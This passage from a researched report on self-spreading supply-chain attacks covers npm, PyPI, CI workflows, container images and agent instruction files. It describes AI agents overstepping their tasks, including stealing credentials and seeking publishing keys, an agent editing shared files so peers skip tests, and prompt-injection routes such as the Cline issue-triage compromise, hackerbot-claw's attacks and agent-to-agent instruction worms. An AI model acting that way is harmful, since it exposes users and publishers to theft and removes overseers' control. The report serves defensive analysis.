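With the shares in the first row, R passes 1 at nine installs. A new package under an unknown name may never get nine installs from anyone except scanners, whereas a popular one can get them within seconds. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in March 2026, most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, but in these attacks it arrived in packages already in wide use.

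A worm can still start small. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that began with 19 npm packages whose names imitated popular tools. Few people may install a lookalike, but if one of them maintains a popular package, the worm can spread through that package to many more users.

The share of machines where the code runs depends partly on the attacker's competence. In May 2026, attackers published altered versions of the AI company Mistral's packages on npm and PyPI. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) found that the npm versions referred to a file by the wrong name, so their install script failed. This made both the share and R zero for the npm versions.

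The 29 in the last row of the table comes from the ChainDrop worm. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security firm StepSecurity, reports that attackers planted the worm in 11 packages and that it then altered 433 more by itself. Of the 433 packages, 407 belonged to 14 namespaces, the prefixes that organisations use for their package names on npm. That is an average of 29 packages per namespace, but the median is only 6.5, because the largest namespace had 141 affected packages and three had one each. One credential may cover several namespaces, so these figures only approximate the number of packages per credential.

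An average can therefore mislead, because a worm may fail to spread from almost every machine it reaches and still spread widely once it finds a publisher with many packages. In another attack in May 2026, a single npm account gave attackers the right to publish 323 packages, as The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reports. They released most of the altered versions within 22 minutes.

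The formula also doesn't account for overlap. In the first example, eight machines hold a usable credential (200 × 0.8 × 0.05). If these machines belong to four pairs of colleagues who maintain the same packages, the worm gets 12 new packages instead of 24. Overlap grows as the worm spreads, since packages from one organisation tend to end up on the same machines.

Removal also lowers R, because once a registry recognises a worm, infected packages published afterwards are available for less time. R can start at 24 and fall below 1 the same day. During the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025, npm began to block uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* by GitHub, which owns npm.

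R also doesn't measure how fast a worm spreads. The first ChainDrop package that Likhith attributes to the worm itself appeared about three minutes after the attackers' first release. A worm with a modest R and a three-minute cycle can go through many rounds of spreading before anyone at the registry reads the first report.

The shares in the example are illustrative, and they are far too high for at least one real case. In March 2026, machines downloaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, more than 119,000 times. With the other figures unchanged, the formula would predict over 14,000 further hijacked packages, but PyPI's report describes only one, telnyx. Downloads overstate the number of machines, since a build server may download the same file many times a day, and most LiteLLM users have probably never published a package. The malware also collected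 credentials but, as far as PyPI's report describes, did not publish packages, so the attackers had to use the stolen credentials themselves.

### How attackers got in and how long their releases lasted

Shai-Hulud entered npm through maintainers' accounts that attackers had taken over. Its successors used other ways in.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Many projects run Trivy in the same pipelines that build and publish their releases, so attackers who compromise Trivy can use it to steal publishing credentials. According to Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in late February to take a powerful access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the credentials the team had missed to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's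 build step to malicious code. LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, which let the attackers steal LiteLLM's PyPI token.

CanisterWorm, which appeared the same month, spread automatically. iTnews reports that it began with credentials stolen from a legitimate npm publisher and reached nearly 50 packages. The security firm Aikido suspected TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy attack, but another firm, Socket, did not make a definite attribution. At that stage the worm carried only a harmless test string where its backdoor would go. Eriksen, who analysed it for Aikido, concluded that the attacker was checking that the worm could spread before adding the harmful part.

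In May, attackers published through TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites, without stealing an npm token. They got their own code to run inside the project's automated workflows on GitHub. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) explains that they took a short-lived identity token there, which npm accepts under trusted publishing. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers then published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Trusted publishing had removed the stored token, but anyone who ran code in the right part of the pipeline could still publish.

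The attackers behind the ChainDrop worm took over one maintainer's GitHub account and used that person's normal release workflows to publish the first 11 packages. In later rounds, the worm used credentials from infected machines. It could publish with a stored npm token or, in some workflows, through trusted publishing.

Two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python toolkit for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI on 17 November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*. The attacker could upload the second after PyPI had quarantined the first because taking down a release does not revoke the right to publish another. Nobody has explained how the attacker gained that right.

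The agent-framework code stole credentials but is not known to have published anything by itself. It also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services and build systems. Paulsen, of the software company Coder, concluded that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". By this reasoning, a machine can hold a usable credential even if a search of its files would find none.

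| Attack | Malicious packages | What is known about removal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | More than 500 | GitHub calls it immediate but gives no hours | GitHub |
| LiteLLM and telnyx, March 2026 | 2 | Quarantine after 2 h 32 min and 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| CanisterWorm, March 2026 | Nearly 50 | No time reported | iTnews |
| TanStack wave, 11 May 2026 | More than 170 on npm, 2 on PyPI | PyPI had quarantined its two by about 03:05 UTC the next day | SafeDep |
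| ChainDrop, 4 August 2026 | 444 | About 1 h 40 min for the first package, more than 7 hours for the slowest | Likhith |
| agent-framework, 17 November 2026 | 1, in two versions | Quarantine of both versions, no times reported | Help Net Security |

Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, put LiteLLM's exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure of two and a half hours fits the 119,000 downloads better. Over 40 minutes, those downloads would average almost 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute across all versions. Over two and a half hours, they average about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. PyPI takes this as a sign that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and fetched the newest.

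The ChainDrop totals also vary. Likhith counted 2,212 malicious versions on the first day, a total that high because the worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the number at over 1,300. Download figures are an even less reliable guide to the damage. The first package, keyv, gets about 150 million downloads a week, but its malicious release was version 6.0.0, which a project that accepted only 5.x releases would not have installed.

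Hardly anyone has published a count of infected machines. The worm in the AntV attack used stolen GitHub tokens to create public repositories with a distinctive description, and researchers found more than 2,500 of them. The number of infected environments could be lower, because StepSecurity says the worm created at least one repository with each stolen token, and it may have created several with some. It is therefore doubtful that the repository count is a minimum for the number of infected environments, as StepSecurity treats it.

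Installing such a package can harm a company well beyond its own releases. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies the TanStack attack reached and later faced a ransom demand. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), Grafana Labs reported that the intrusion had stayed within its GitHub environment and not reached customers' production systems. According to its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments before releasing a clean version on 30 March, six days after the attack.

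### Agents as targets: the Cline release

If an agent's environment holds a publishing token and the agent installs an infected package, the worm can steal the token just as it would from a developer's laptop. The model's good judgement won't prevent this. Agents may pick up bad releases sooner than developers do, since they often install packages on fresh machines with nobody watching.

Unlike ordinary build servers, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Because they act on text they read, an attacker can plant instructions in a bug report, web page or file that the agent will read as part of its work. The SANDWORM_MODE worm used prompt injection to collect secrets. It added a rogue tool server to the settings of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, and the server gave the assistant hidden instructions to read sensitive files and pass on their contents.

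The best-documented case of an agent in a build pipeline leading to an unauthorised release involves Cline, a coding agent available on npm. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up a workflow in which Claude read and sorted every new issue (a bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and that Claude could run shell commands.

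Claude had no publishing token in this workflow. It could read the repository and edit issues but not change the code. However, the workflow shared a cache, which holds files that later builds reuse, with the one that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could plant files in the cache. The nightly workflow would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

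Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that the nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because npm and the two extension marketplaces that Cline used did not separate the two kinds of release. Khan, a security researcher, had found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

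Cline also tried to replace its credentials that day, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. npm's management page showed no active tokens, so the mistake went unnoticed. On 17 February, an outsider used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline. It stayed up for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the machines of people who had meant to install only Cline.

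The attacker very likely got the token by misdirecting Claude, but this is not proven. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January. In its title, the attacker had written an instruction for Claude to install a helper package from the attacker's copy of the project, using wording from Khan's public test repository. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes after opening it. Bargury is highly confident that this is how the theft began. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* is more cautious and notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Cline's post-mortem blames the workflow but doesn't include a log of Claude running the command.

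Whether the release was malicious depends on the definition. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project, that the rest of the package was identical to the previous version and that the impact on users was low. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, but objects to the low severity rating. That objection seems fair, because the same token could have published a worm to everyone who installed Cline that day. The actual release collected no credentials, so its R was zero.

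As with Claude on PyPI, a list of the agent's tokens would not have revealed the danger, because none of them could publish. The danger arose because the agent shared a cache with workflows that handled publishing credentials. Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using caches in those workflows. Rizwan compares giving an agent a shell and untrusted input to giving every GitHub user a shell.

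### Agents as attackers' tools: hackerbot-claw

Four days after the Cline release, an AI agent itself began attacking build pipelines. Its GitHub account, hackerbot-claw, described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that between 21 February and 2 March 2026 the agent looked for projects whose workflows would run a stranger's code with the project's permissions.

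It attacked at least seven repositories, including ones belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Sharma's post says in one place that its code ran in at least four of them and in another that it ran in at least six. It stole a token with write access to the repository of awesome-go, a popular list of software written in the Go language. The theft took six attempts over 18 hours, and it adjusted its approach after each failure.

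How independently it worked is uncertain. The main evidence that it was autonomous is the account's own description of itself, and a person may have directed it closely. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, who investigated the attacks on Datadog's repositories, also call it an AI agent designed to attack such workflows. If somebody designed it for that purpose, it was an attacker's tool, regardless of how many decisions it made itself. The account also asked for cryptocurrency donations, which suggests that a person hoped to profit.

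The agent did its most serious damage at Trivy, where it used a flawed workflow to steal an access token on 28 February and made its first change to the repository 19 minutes later. According to Sharma's summary of Aqua Security's disclosure, the stolen token was also used to make the repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions.

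This theft may have started the chain of attacks that ended with LiteLLM. Aqua Security treats the late-February intrusion and the 19 March attack as stages of one operation, connected by credentials that Aqua failed to replace. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* says only that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to collect the new credentials. Even if the two stages are connected, TeamPCP may not have run hackerbot-claw. Two attackers could have exploited the same flawed workflow, or one could have obtained credentials from the other. An AI agent may therefore have made 119,000 downloads of malware possible, but nobody has shown this.

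hackerbot-claw also tried to misdirect another agent. A project called ambient-code used Claude to review proposed changes, and its workflow loaded the instruction file from the change under review. hackerbot-claw replaced that file with instructions to alter the project and post a fake approval. When that failed, it tried again with instructions that looked like an ordinary review policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts, refused to follow them and warned the maintainers not to merge the changes.

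The refusals are encouraging, but the project did not have to depend on them. Its workflow limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so Claude could not have changed the project's files even if the instructions had fooled it. In Cline's workflow, Claude had a full shell. An attacker can gain much more from a single success when the agent can run any command. These two cases can't establish how often such instructions succeed, because the wording differed and the models probably did too.

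### Has an agent started a self-spreading package on its own?

No AI agent is publicly known to have started a self-spreading package without a person telling it to. People appear to have launched all the worms described above, though some may have used AI to write them.

Agents have carried out parts of the cycle unprompted. Claude's package on PyPI stole credentials, but Claude used them to enter a company's database rather than to publish more packages. OpenAI's agents on RubyGems came closer by trying to get other users' publishing keys, apparently without success. Even a successful theft would only have given the agents another account to publish from. For the spread to continue without the agents, the packages themselves would have had to find more credentials and use them to publish.

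*'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reports that researchers have built a worm in which AI makes decisions that human hackers normally make. The worm spreads from device to device without needing a package registry or further human guidance. But people built and started it as an experiment, so it is evidence of what such software can do, not of what agents choose to do.

Most tasks give an agent little reason to start a worm. Claude was trying to get a flag and OpenAI's agents were trying to get documents, and a few credentials or accounts were enough for either. A worm might look useful to an agent that needed access to many machines, or that had to get into one company without knowing which of its suppliers to go through. An agent could also unknowingly help a worm spread by installing an infected package on a machine that holds a publishing token.

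The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a registry records which account published a package but not who was using the account. Four months passed before anyone publicly connected the RubyGems packages with OpenAI. Author names can also mislead. The malware in the TanStack wave saved some of its stolen data to GitHub under an author name and address that pointed to Claude, though nothing suggests that Claude was involved.

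## Container images, build workflows and agent instruction files

An agent can affect other people's machines without publishing a package, by moving an image tag, changing a build step that other projects use, or editing a text file that other agents follow. The three conditions for propagation still apply, but these routes differ in who the consumer is, when it fetches and what it can access.

| Medium | Who fetches it | When | Authority it gets |
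|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Build machines and servers | At a build or deployment | The service's access to data and networks |
| Shared build step | Other projects' pipelines | At each run | The pipeline's secrets, sometimes including publishing tokens |
| Deployment template | Deployment tools | When a team creates or updates a system | Often an account that can change much of a company's cloud |
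| Agent instruction file | Agents working in the repository | At the start of a session | Whatever the agent's user lets it do |
| Skill | Agents whose users installed it | During a task that seems to need it | The agent's access |
| Tool-server listing | Agents connected to the server | When they connect | The agent's access, including its other tools |
| Model or dataset | Programs that load it | At loading | The program's access |

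### Image tags and the services behind them

An agent that can move an image tag can change what every later deployment under that tag runs. Most images build on a base image, which supplies the operating system and common tools. Suppose thirty services at a company share a base image. Every Monday evening, an agent rebuilds it to pick up security fixes, then moves the tag `base:3` to the new version. Building a service copies the base into that service's own image, so a new base reaches production only after the service is rebuilt and redeployed.

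One Monday, the agent installs a malicious package in the base without noticing:

| Services | How they use the base | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | By tag, with a build and deployment every night | All 18 run the package by Tuesday morning |
| 8 | By tag, with a build and deployment only when a developer changes the code | Two build on Tuesday and get the package, six do not |
| 4 | By digest | They keep the old base |

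Twenty services now run the package, and it has the same access as each service it runs in. In the payment service, it can read payment data, even though the agent could never log in there. On Wednesday the company moves the tag back to the old base, and 18 of the services recover that night. The other two, which built on Tuesday, keep the bad copy until a developer next changes their code, which could take months. Checking the tag during that time won't reveal the problem, because the tag points to the old base again.

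The four services pinned to digests avoided the package, but they also miss the security fixes. According to *Docker-based CI/CD for Rocq/OCaml projects* (2025), the images for each release of Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, need regular rebuilding because they contain a whole Linux distribution. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) found contradictory advice: some publications recommend digests, and others recommend tags that move to newer images. One compromise is to use digests and have a tool regularly propose newer ones. But if the project merges those proposals automatically, the tool only delays a bad image.

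In April 2026, an attacker published malicious images of KICS, the security company Checkmarx's scanner for deployment templates and similar files. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks*, the attacker logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials at about 12:35 UTC on 22 April. The attacker pointed five existing tags, including `latest` and `v2.1.20`, at the malicious images and created two new tags for version 2.1.21, which had no matching release in the scanner's source code. The altered scanner still worked, but it also sent the attacker its results, which routinely contain credentials and details of a company's internal systems.

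The new image triggered a review at Docker within about half an hour, and Docker then quarantined the repository. It notified what it called a small number of users who had pulled the images, but did not say how many. In the Trivy compromise a month earlier, users were at risk for more than three days, according to the dates in Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

Immutable tags would have prevented only part of the KICS attack. A publisher can lock a version tag such as `v2.1.20`, but `latest` has to move to be useful, and an attacker with the publisher's credentials can still add a new version. Disabling the images on Docker Hub didn't remove copies already saved elsewhere. Docker told users to purge those copies from their build machines and registry proxies, because downloading a clean image leaves the older ones in place.

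### Build steps that run with other projects' secrets

A shared build step, which GitHub calls an action, runs inside other projects' pipelines, where publishing tokens and cloud keys are often available. In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a proposed change affects.

Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the attack back to November 2024. The attackers got into SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in code, and from there into reviewdog, a group of code-review tools. The tj-actions pipeline used a reviewdog action, which the attackers altered to obtain a token that could write to changed-files. They first targeted an open-source project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but they couldn't use its secrets or publish its packages. They then attacked everyone who used changed-files.

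On 14 March, the attackers pointed the action's version tags at a single malicious commit. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, found 346 moved tags in an archived copy of the repository. Of these, 340 had stayed the same for at least 148 days, so choosing an old, established version gave no protection. A pipeline set to use v39 executed the attackers' code on its next run. The code printed the pipeline's secrets to its log, which anyone can usually read on a public project. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists npm tokens among the secrets at risk, so the attack could also have led to malicious packages.

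More than 23,000 repositories used the action, but far fewer leaked secrets. The security firm Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to it, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Of those, 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Some of the others referred to the action by commit, and some ran it before the tags moved. SecurityWeek reports that most of the leaked secrets were tokens that expired when the run ended. However, the attackers had needed only one longer-lived token to get from reviewdog into tj-actions.

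A moved tag is not suspicious in itself. In public code archived between 2016 and 2025, Rapaport and colleagues counted 626,008 tag moves, 68% of which changed the files the tag pointed to. The archive doesn't record why, but GitHub has encouraged maintainers in its guidance to move major-version tags such as `v4` to newer releases.

Projects that had pinned changed-files to a safe commit avoided the malicious code, but few projects did this. In a sample of 382 workflows, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that only 6.3% pinned even one action to a commit. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to require pinning and block particular actions (GitHub, 2025). Switching takes some work. An engineer at the security company Semgrep made about 80 pull requests in a couple of days to enforce pinning across some 350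 repositories, according to the company's *Speedrunrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* (2026).

Fixing an action to one commit doesn't fix the other actions it calls by tag. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced lockfiles for workflows, which record the exact commit of every action, including nested ones. Two weeks later, GitHub (2026) made them generally available. Administrators can now require lockfiles; otherwise, projects have to opt in. GitHub warns that a lockfile doesn't determine whether the code it records is safe.

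If an agent maintains a shared action, projects that use a lockfile won't run the agent's changes until they update it. The lockfile doesn't restrict an agent that can edit the project directly, since that agent can change the workflow and the lockfile together.

GitHub has also started to limit what a shared step can access. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that credentials are passed broadly to reusable workflows by default, and planned to let projects tie each secret to particular workflows. Since June, workflows with less trusted triggers have had only read access to the shared cache, according to a later GitHub update. This cache restriction would probably have blocked the suspected route from Claude's issue-sorting workflow to Cline's publishing tokens.

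Deployment templates can spread a change without containing any code. A template describes the servers, networks and permissions a team wants, and a deployment tool creates them. If an agent loosens a network rule in a shared template to make a test pass, every team that later deploys from it will open the same hole in its own system, and the tool will report success.

### Text that other agents obey

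Agents take instructions from several kinds of text. Researchers have studied attacks on coding agents through content that includes rule files, skills, tool descriptions and README pages, according to *Beyond the Payload* (2026). *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues hijacked AI code editors through rule files, templates and tool servers, with success rates of up to 84%.

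Instructions spread only if an agent that obeys them also writes them where another agent will read them. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an experimental attack in which an agent copies the attacker's text into its own `AGENTS.md`. The agent software loads that file when it next starts, and the agent then acts on the text and passes it to other agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), instructions passed between different agent products without human action. They survived restarts because they were in files that the products load automatically.

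Neither worm needs a publishing token or a package registry, because an agent that can edit files in a shared repository can already write instructions that other agents read. But researchers designed both worms to spread, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often an agent would pass on instructions in ordinary work.

Tool servers create a similar opening. A tool server gives an agent abilities, such as searching a database, and describes each one in text that the agent reads. Whoever runs the server can usually change these descriptions without the user installing anything, much as a publisher can move a tag. The SANDWORM_MODE worm used a rogue tool server.

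### Malicious skills on public marketplaces

Attackers have already published malicious skills in large numbers. On 1 February 2026, the security firm Koi Security disclosed the best-known case, a coordinated campaign on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw agent skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, the security research group Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. One account had published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallet data, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank them above legitimate skills.

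Other researchers reported much lower numbers, partly because they counted only skills they had individually confirmed as malicious. *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub by hand. The researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed from their behaviour that 157 of 98,380 skills (about 0.16%) were malicious. One actor was responsible for 54% of the activity.

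These counts can't be added together because they may include the same skills. The 76 also include copies that attackers republished under new names or accounts. Still, the studies each found that a few prolific publishers were behind much of the problem, which made removal easier. The platforms took down all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a later scan of several marketplaces that still found 82 skills hiding malicious content behind a function that looked legitimate.

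The attackers needed only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub. The waiting period does little to stop people, because they can register accounts in advance. It might have worked better against Claude, whose run on PyPI involved far less than a week of active work. But it wouldn't stop an agent that runs for weeks or finds the login details of an older account.

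A malicious package usually acts when somebody installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill acts while an agent is working on a user's task, so its actions can look like part of that task. For example, reading a password file can pass for part of logging in. But 607 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), or 86.3%, used a cruder method that required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The text of these skills was mainly a way to get someone to install ordinary malware, so checks on what an agent installs could catch many of these attacks.

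Two other skills in that collection are more worrying. They redefined the agent's purpose to include gaining influence on a platform and spreading itself, and a script rewrote the agent's prompt to match. These skills were on a public marketplace, though no outbreak seems to have followed.

Harmless intentions don't make a skill safe to copy either, as the spread of the invented package name react-codeshift showed.

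### Models and datasets that can run code

Hubs such as Hugging Face distribute AI models and datasets by name, and a program that downloads a model normally gets the newest version unless the program's developer has specified an older one. A model consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats can also contain code. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which can run commands when a program loads the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and descriptive text. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has blocked most code in pickle files by default since early 2025.

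Some models need extra Python files from their repository to work. Hugging Face's main library runs these only if the user explicitly allows it, usually by changing one setting. A coding agent trying to get a program working may change that setting itself, just as it may confirm an npx download.

A dataset can also cause code to run if the software that opens it has flaws, as in the Hugging Face breach. If a company's software automatically acts on a model's answers, someone can influence what the software does by publishing an altered version of that model, even if the model contains no code.

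### When an agent edits its own team's instructions

Suppose an agent notices that its team's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together, are slow and often fail for no good reason. It adds a line to the shared `AGENTS.md` telling agents to skip them. By the next morning, twelve colleagues' agents have also stopped running the tests, including one agent that can release software to customers.

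Even though the agent meant well, its edit counts as propagation through publication because the colleagues' sessions loaded the file as usual and their agents followed its instructions using their own access.

Calling an edit to a shared instruction file propagation means that the edit can affect people who never saw it, which is a good reason to check it as carefully as a release. The term may sound alarming for ordinary teamwork, since teams share these files precisely to change what everyone's agent does. But it doesn't imply that the edit was wrong. Routine package releases also count as propagation, and most of them do no harm.

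If the agent can only propose the edit and a colleague has to merge it, the colleague decides whether to publish. Even then, an automated reviewer might load the proposed file while checking it, as happened at ambient-code.

Code review formally covers these files. They are in the same repository as the code, so reviewers can see which lines changed, and the project's history records who changed them. But code review relies heavily on tests, and in this example no test would fail, because the agents have stopped running the relevant ones. Reviewers may also skim the file as if it were documentation. Careful reading isn't always enough, since the effect of a sentence depends on the model that reads it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* also mentions demonstrations of rule files with backdoors hidden in invisible characters. Nobody seems to have measured how thoroughly teams review such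 edits.

Some changes get no human review. Developers can install skills on their own machines without adding them to the repository, and tool descriptions come from someone else's server. Projects also let bots merge routine updates. According to Gil and colleagues, the malicious change to changed-files got in alongside a bot's update, which the project merged automatically.

Ordinary code can influence agents too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents identical programming tasks and varied only the security of the existing code around them. The tests included 96 tasks that involved writing server software and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Agents copied security flaws from the existing code into their own, and changes to the prompt could reduce this but not prevent it. When the researchers asked the agents to review their work, they often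 recognised the flaws and attributed them to the surrounding code. Because the agents were following an example rather than an instruction, this is at most a borderline case of propagation. Still, agents can spread one another's mistakes even when a team reviews every line of its instruction files.

A better way to check a change to an instruction file would be to run a few standard tasks with the old and new versions and compare what the agents do. In the example, the first comparison would reveal the missing integration tests. This takes longer than reading one changed line, so it makes most sense where the agents that load the file can publish or deploy. Whether they can do so should also affect who has to approve the edit.

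## What stops a bad release after it is published

A registry can withhold or remove a bad release before consumers fetch it, though the first known infection in the axios attack came after 89 seconds. Consumers can decline to install the release or limit what its code can reach if it runs.

### Scanning and quarantine

Registries scan uploads to stop consumers from fetching malware. On 28 July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan each new release before anyone could install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes. npm then publishes the release, holds it for manual review or blocks it.

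False alarms limit how strict a scanner can be. According to OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, npm was already scanning every release in April. GitHub explained then that a person confirmed each detection because wrongly flagging even 1% of releases would disrupt hundreds of legitimate ones a day. Suppose people upload 30,000 harmless releases and 300 malicious ones in a day. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would block 270 malicious releases and 300 harmless ones.

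npm can hold doubtful releases for longer than five minutes, so OpenSourceMalware's argument that a five-minute wait means npm must now block releases automatically doesn't quite follow. Its stronger criticism is that a scan this fast mostly recognises known patterns and will probably miss code that waits for a trigger or downloads its harmful part later. The ChainDrop worm spread through npm a week after the announcement, but GitHub had given no start date for the new scan, so it's unclear whether the worm got past it.

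PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers to scan packages and report malware. It can then quarantine a release, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. According to PyPI, the first report about LiteLLM came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantine took another 1 hour 12 minutes. Quarantine took longer for telnyx, 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, even though reports from trusted reporters triggered it automatically, perhaps because the system had to wait for enough reports.

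| Release in 2026 | How long it was available |
|---|---|
| Claude's package on PyPI | Less than 1 hour |
| LiteLLM | 2 h 32 min |
| axios | About 3 hours until discovery |
| telnyx | 3 h 42 min |
| ChainDrop's packages | From about 1 h 40 min to more than 7 hours |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours |
| Trivy's container images | More than 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' first RubyGems package | Probably about a week |

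These times are much shorter than they used to be. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. But the recent cases mostly involve popular packages or obvious malware, and less conspicuous packages can stay up far longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. The packages from OpenAI's agents had no popular names and collected public documents, and RubyGems acted only when they were being published in large numbers.

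RubyGems also closed sign-ups, so people without an account couldn't publish. This was suited to stopping a flood of releases from new accounts, but it would do nothing against a worm that publishes from established ones. It also shuts out honest newcomers, so a registry can't keep sign-ups closed for long. OpenAI's agents returned ten days after sign-ups reopened.

### Why removing a version isn't enough

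Quarantining a release does not remove the right to publish, so the agent-framework attacker only needed a new version number to follow a quarantined release with another. Help Net Security reports that in the second version the attacker restored one of Microsoft's original files and moved the malicious startup code into a new file, which made the change harder to spot.

To stop the next release, the registry or the project's owner has to find and remove the publishing right. This may mean revoking a token, removing a co-owner or repairing the workflow that trusted publishing relies on. This is also necessary with a well-meaning agent, because if its job is to get a release out, it may treat a takedown as a failed upload and try again with the next version number.

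An attacker with a working credential could also poison old releases, because PyPI let publishers add files to a version long after it came out. The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption* (2026) reports that PyPI decided to refuse new files once a release is 14 days old, to protect versions people already trust.

### Copies that deletion doesn't reach

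Deleting a release from the registry leaves every existing copy in place. Public mirrors copy packages automatically, but *IntelliRadar* (2024) notes that nobody formally notifies them when PyPI removes one. The paper reports finding more than 1,000 malicious packages on popular PyPI mirrors, including ones run by Tsinghua University and Tencent. People had downloaded one of these packages from mirrors over 600 times before the researchers' system identified it. Because mirrors keep deleted malware, *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 23 of them for samples that the registries had already removed.

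A company's caching proxy can also keep serving a bad release after the registry has deleted it. If a developer refreshed a lockfile while the bad release was the newest, the lockfile pins that exact version and records the bad file's hash, so the integrity check passes. An install straight from the registry will then fail and someone will notice, but an install through a proxy that still has a copy will succeed.

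Publishers can also bundle a bad package inside their own. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* describes an npm package that still contained an infected version of another package, `eslint-scope`, after the infection was publicly known. Searching the dependency list for `eslint-scope` might not have revealed the infected copy.

Finally, the code may already be on the consumer's machine. The agent-framework malware installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so StepSecurity advised victims to isolate affected machines before running Python or pip again, and to rebuild them from a clean system.

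### Lockfiles, cooldowns and internal mirrors

A lockfile prevents a consumer from fetching a release that nobody on the project has chosen, and pinning a container image by its digest does the same for images. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in its data had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

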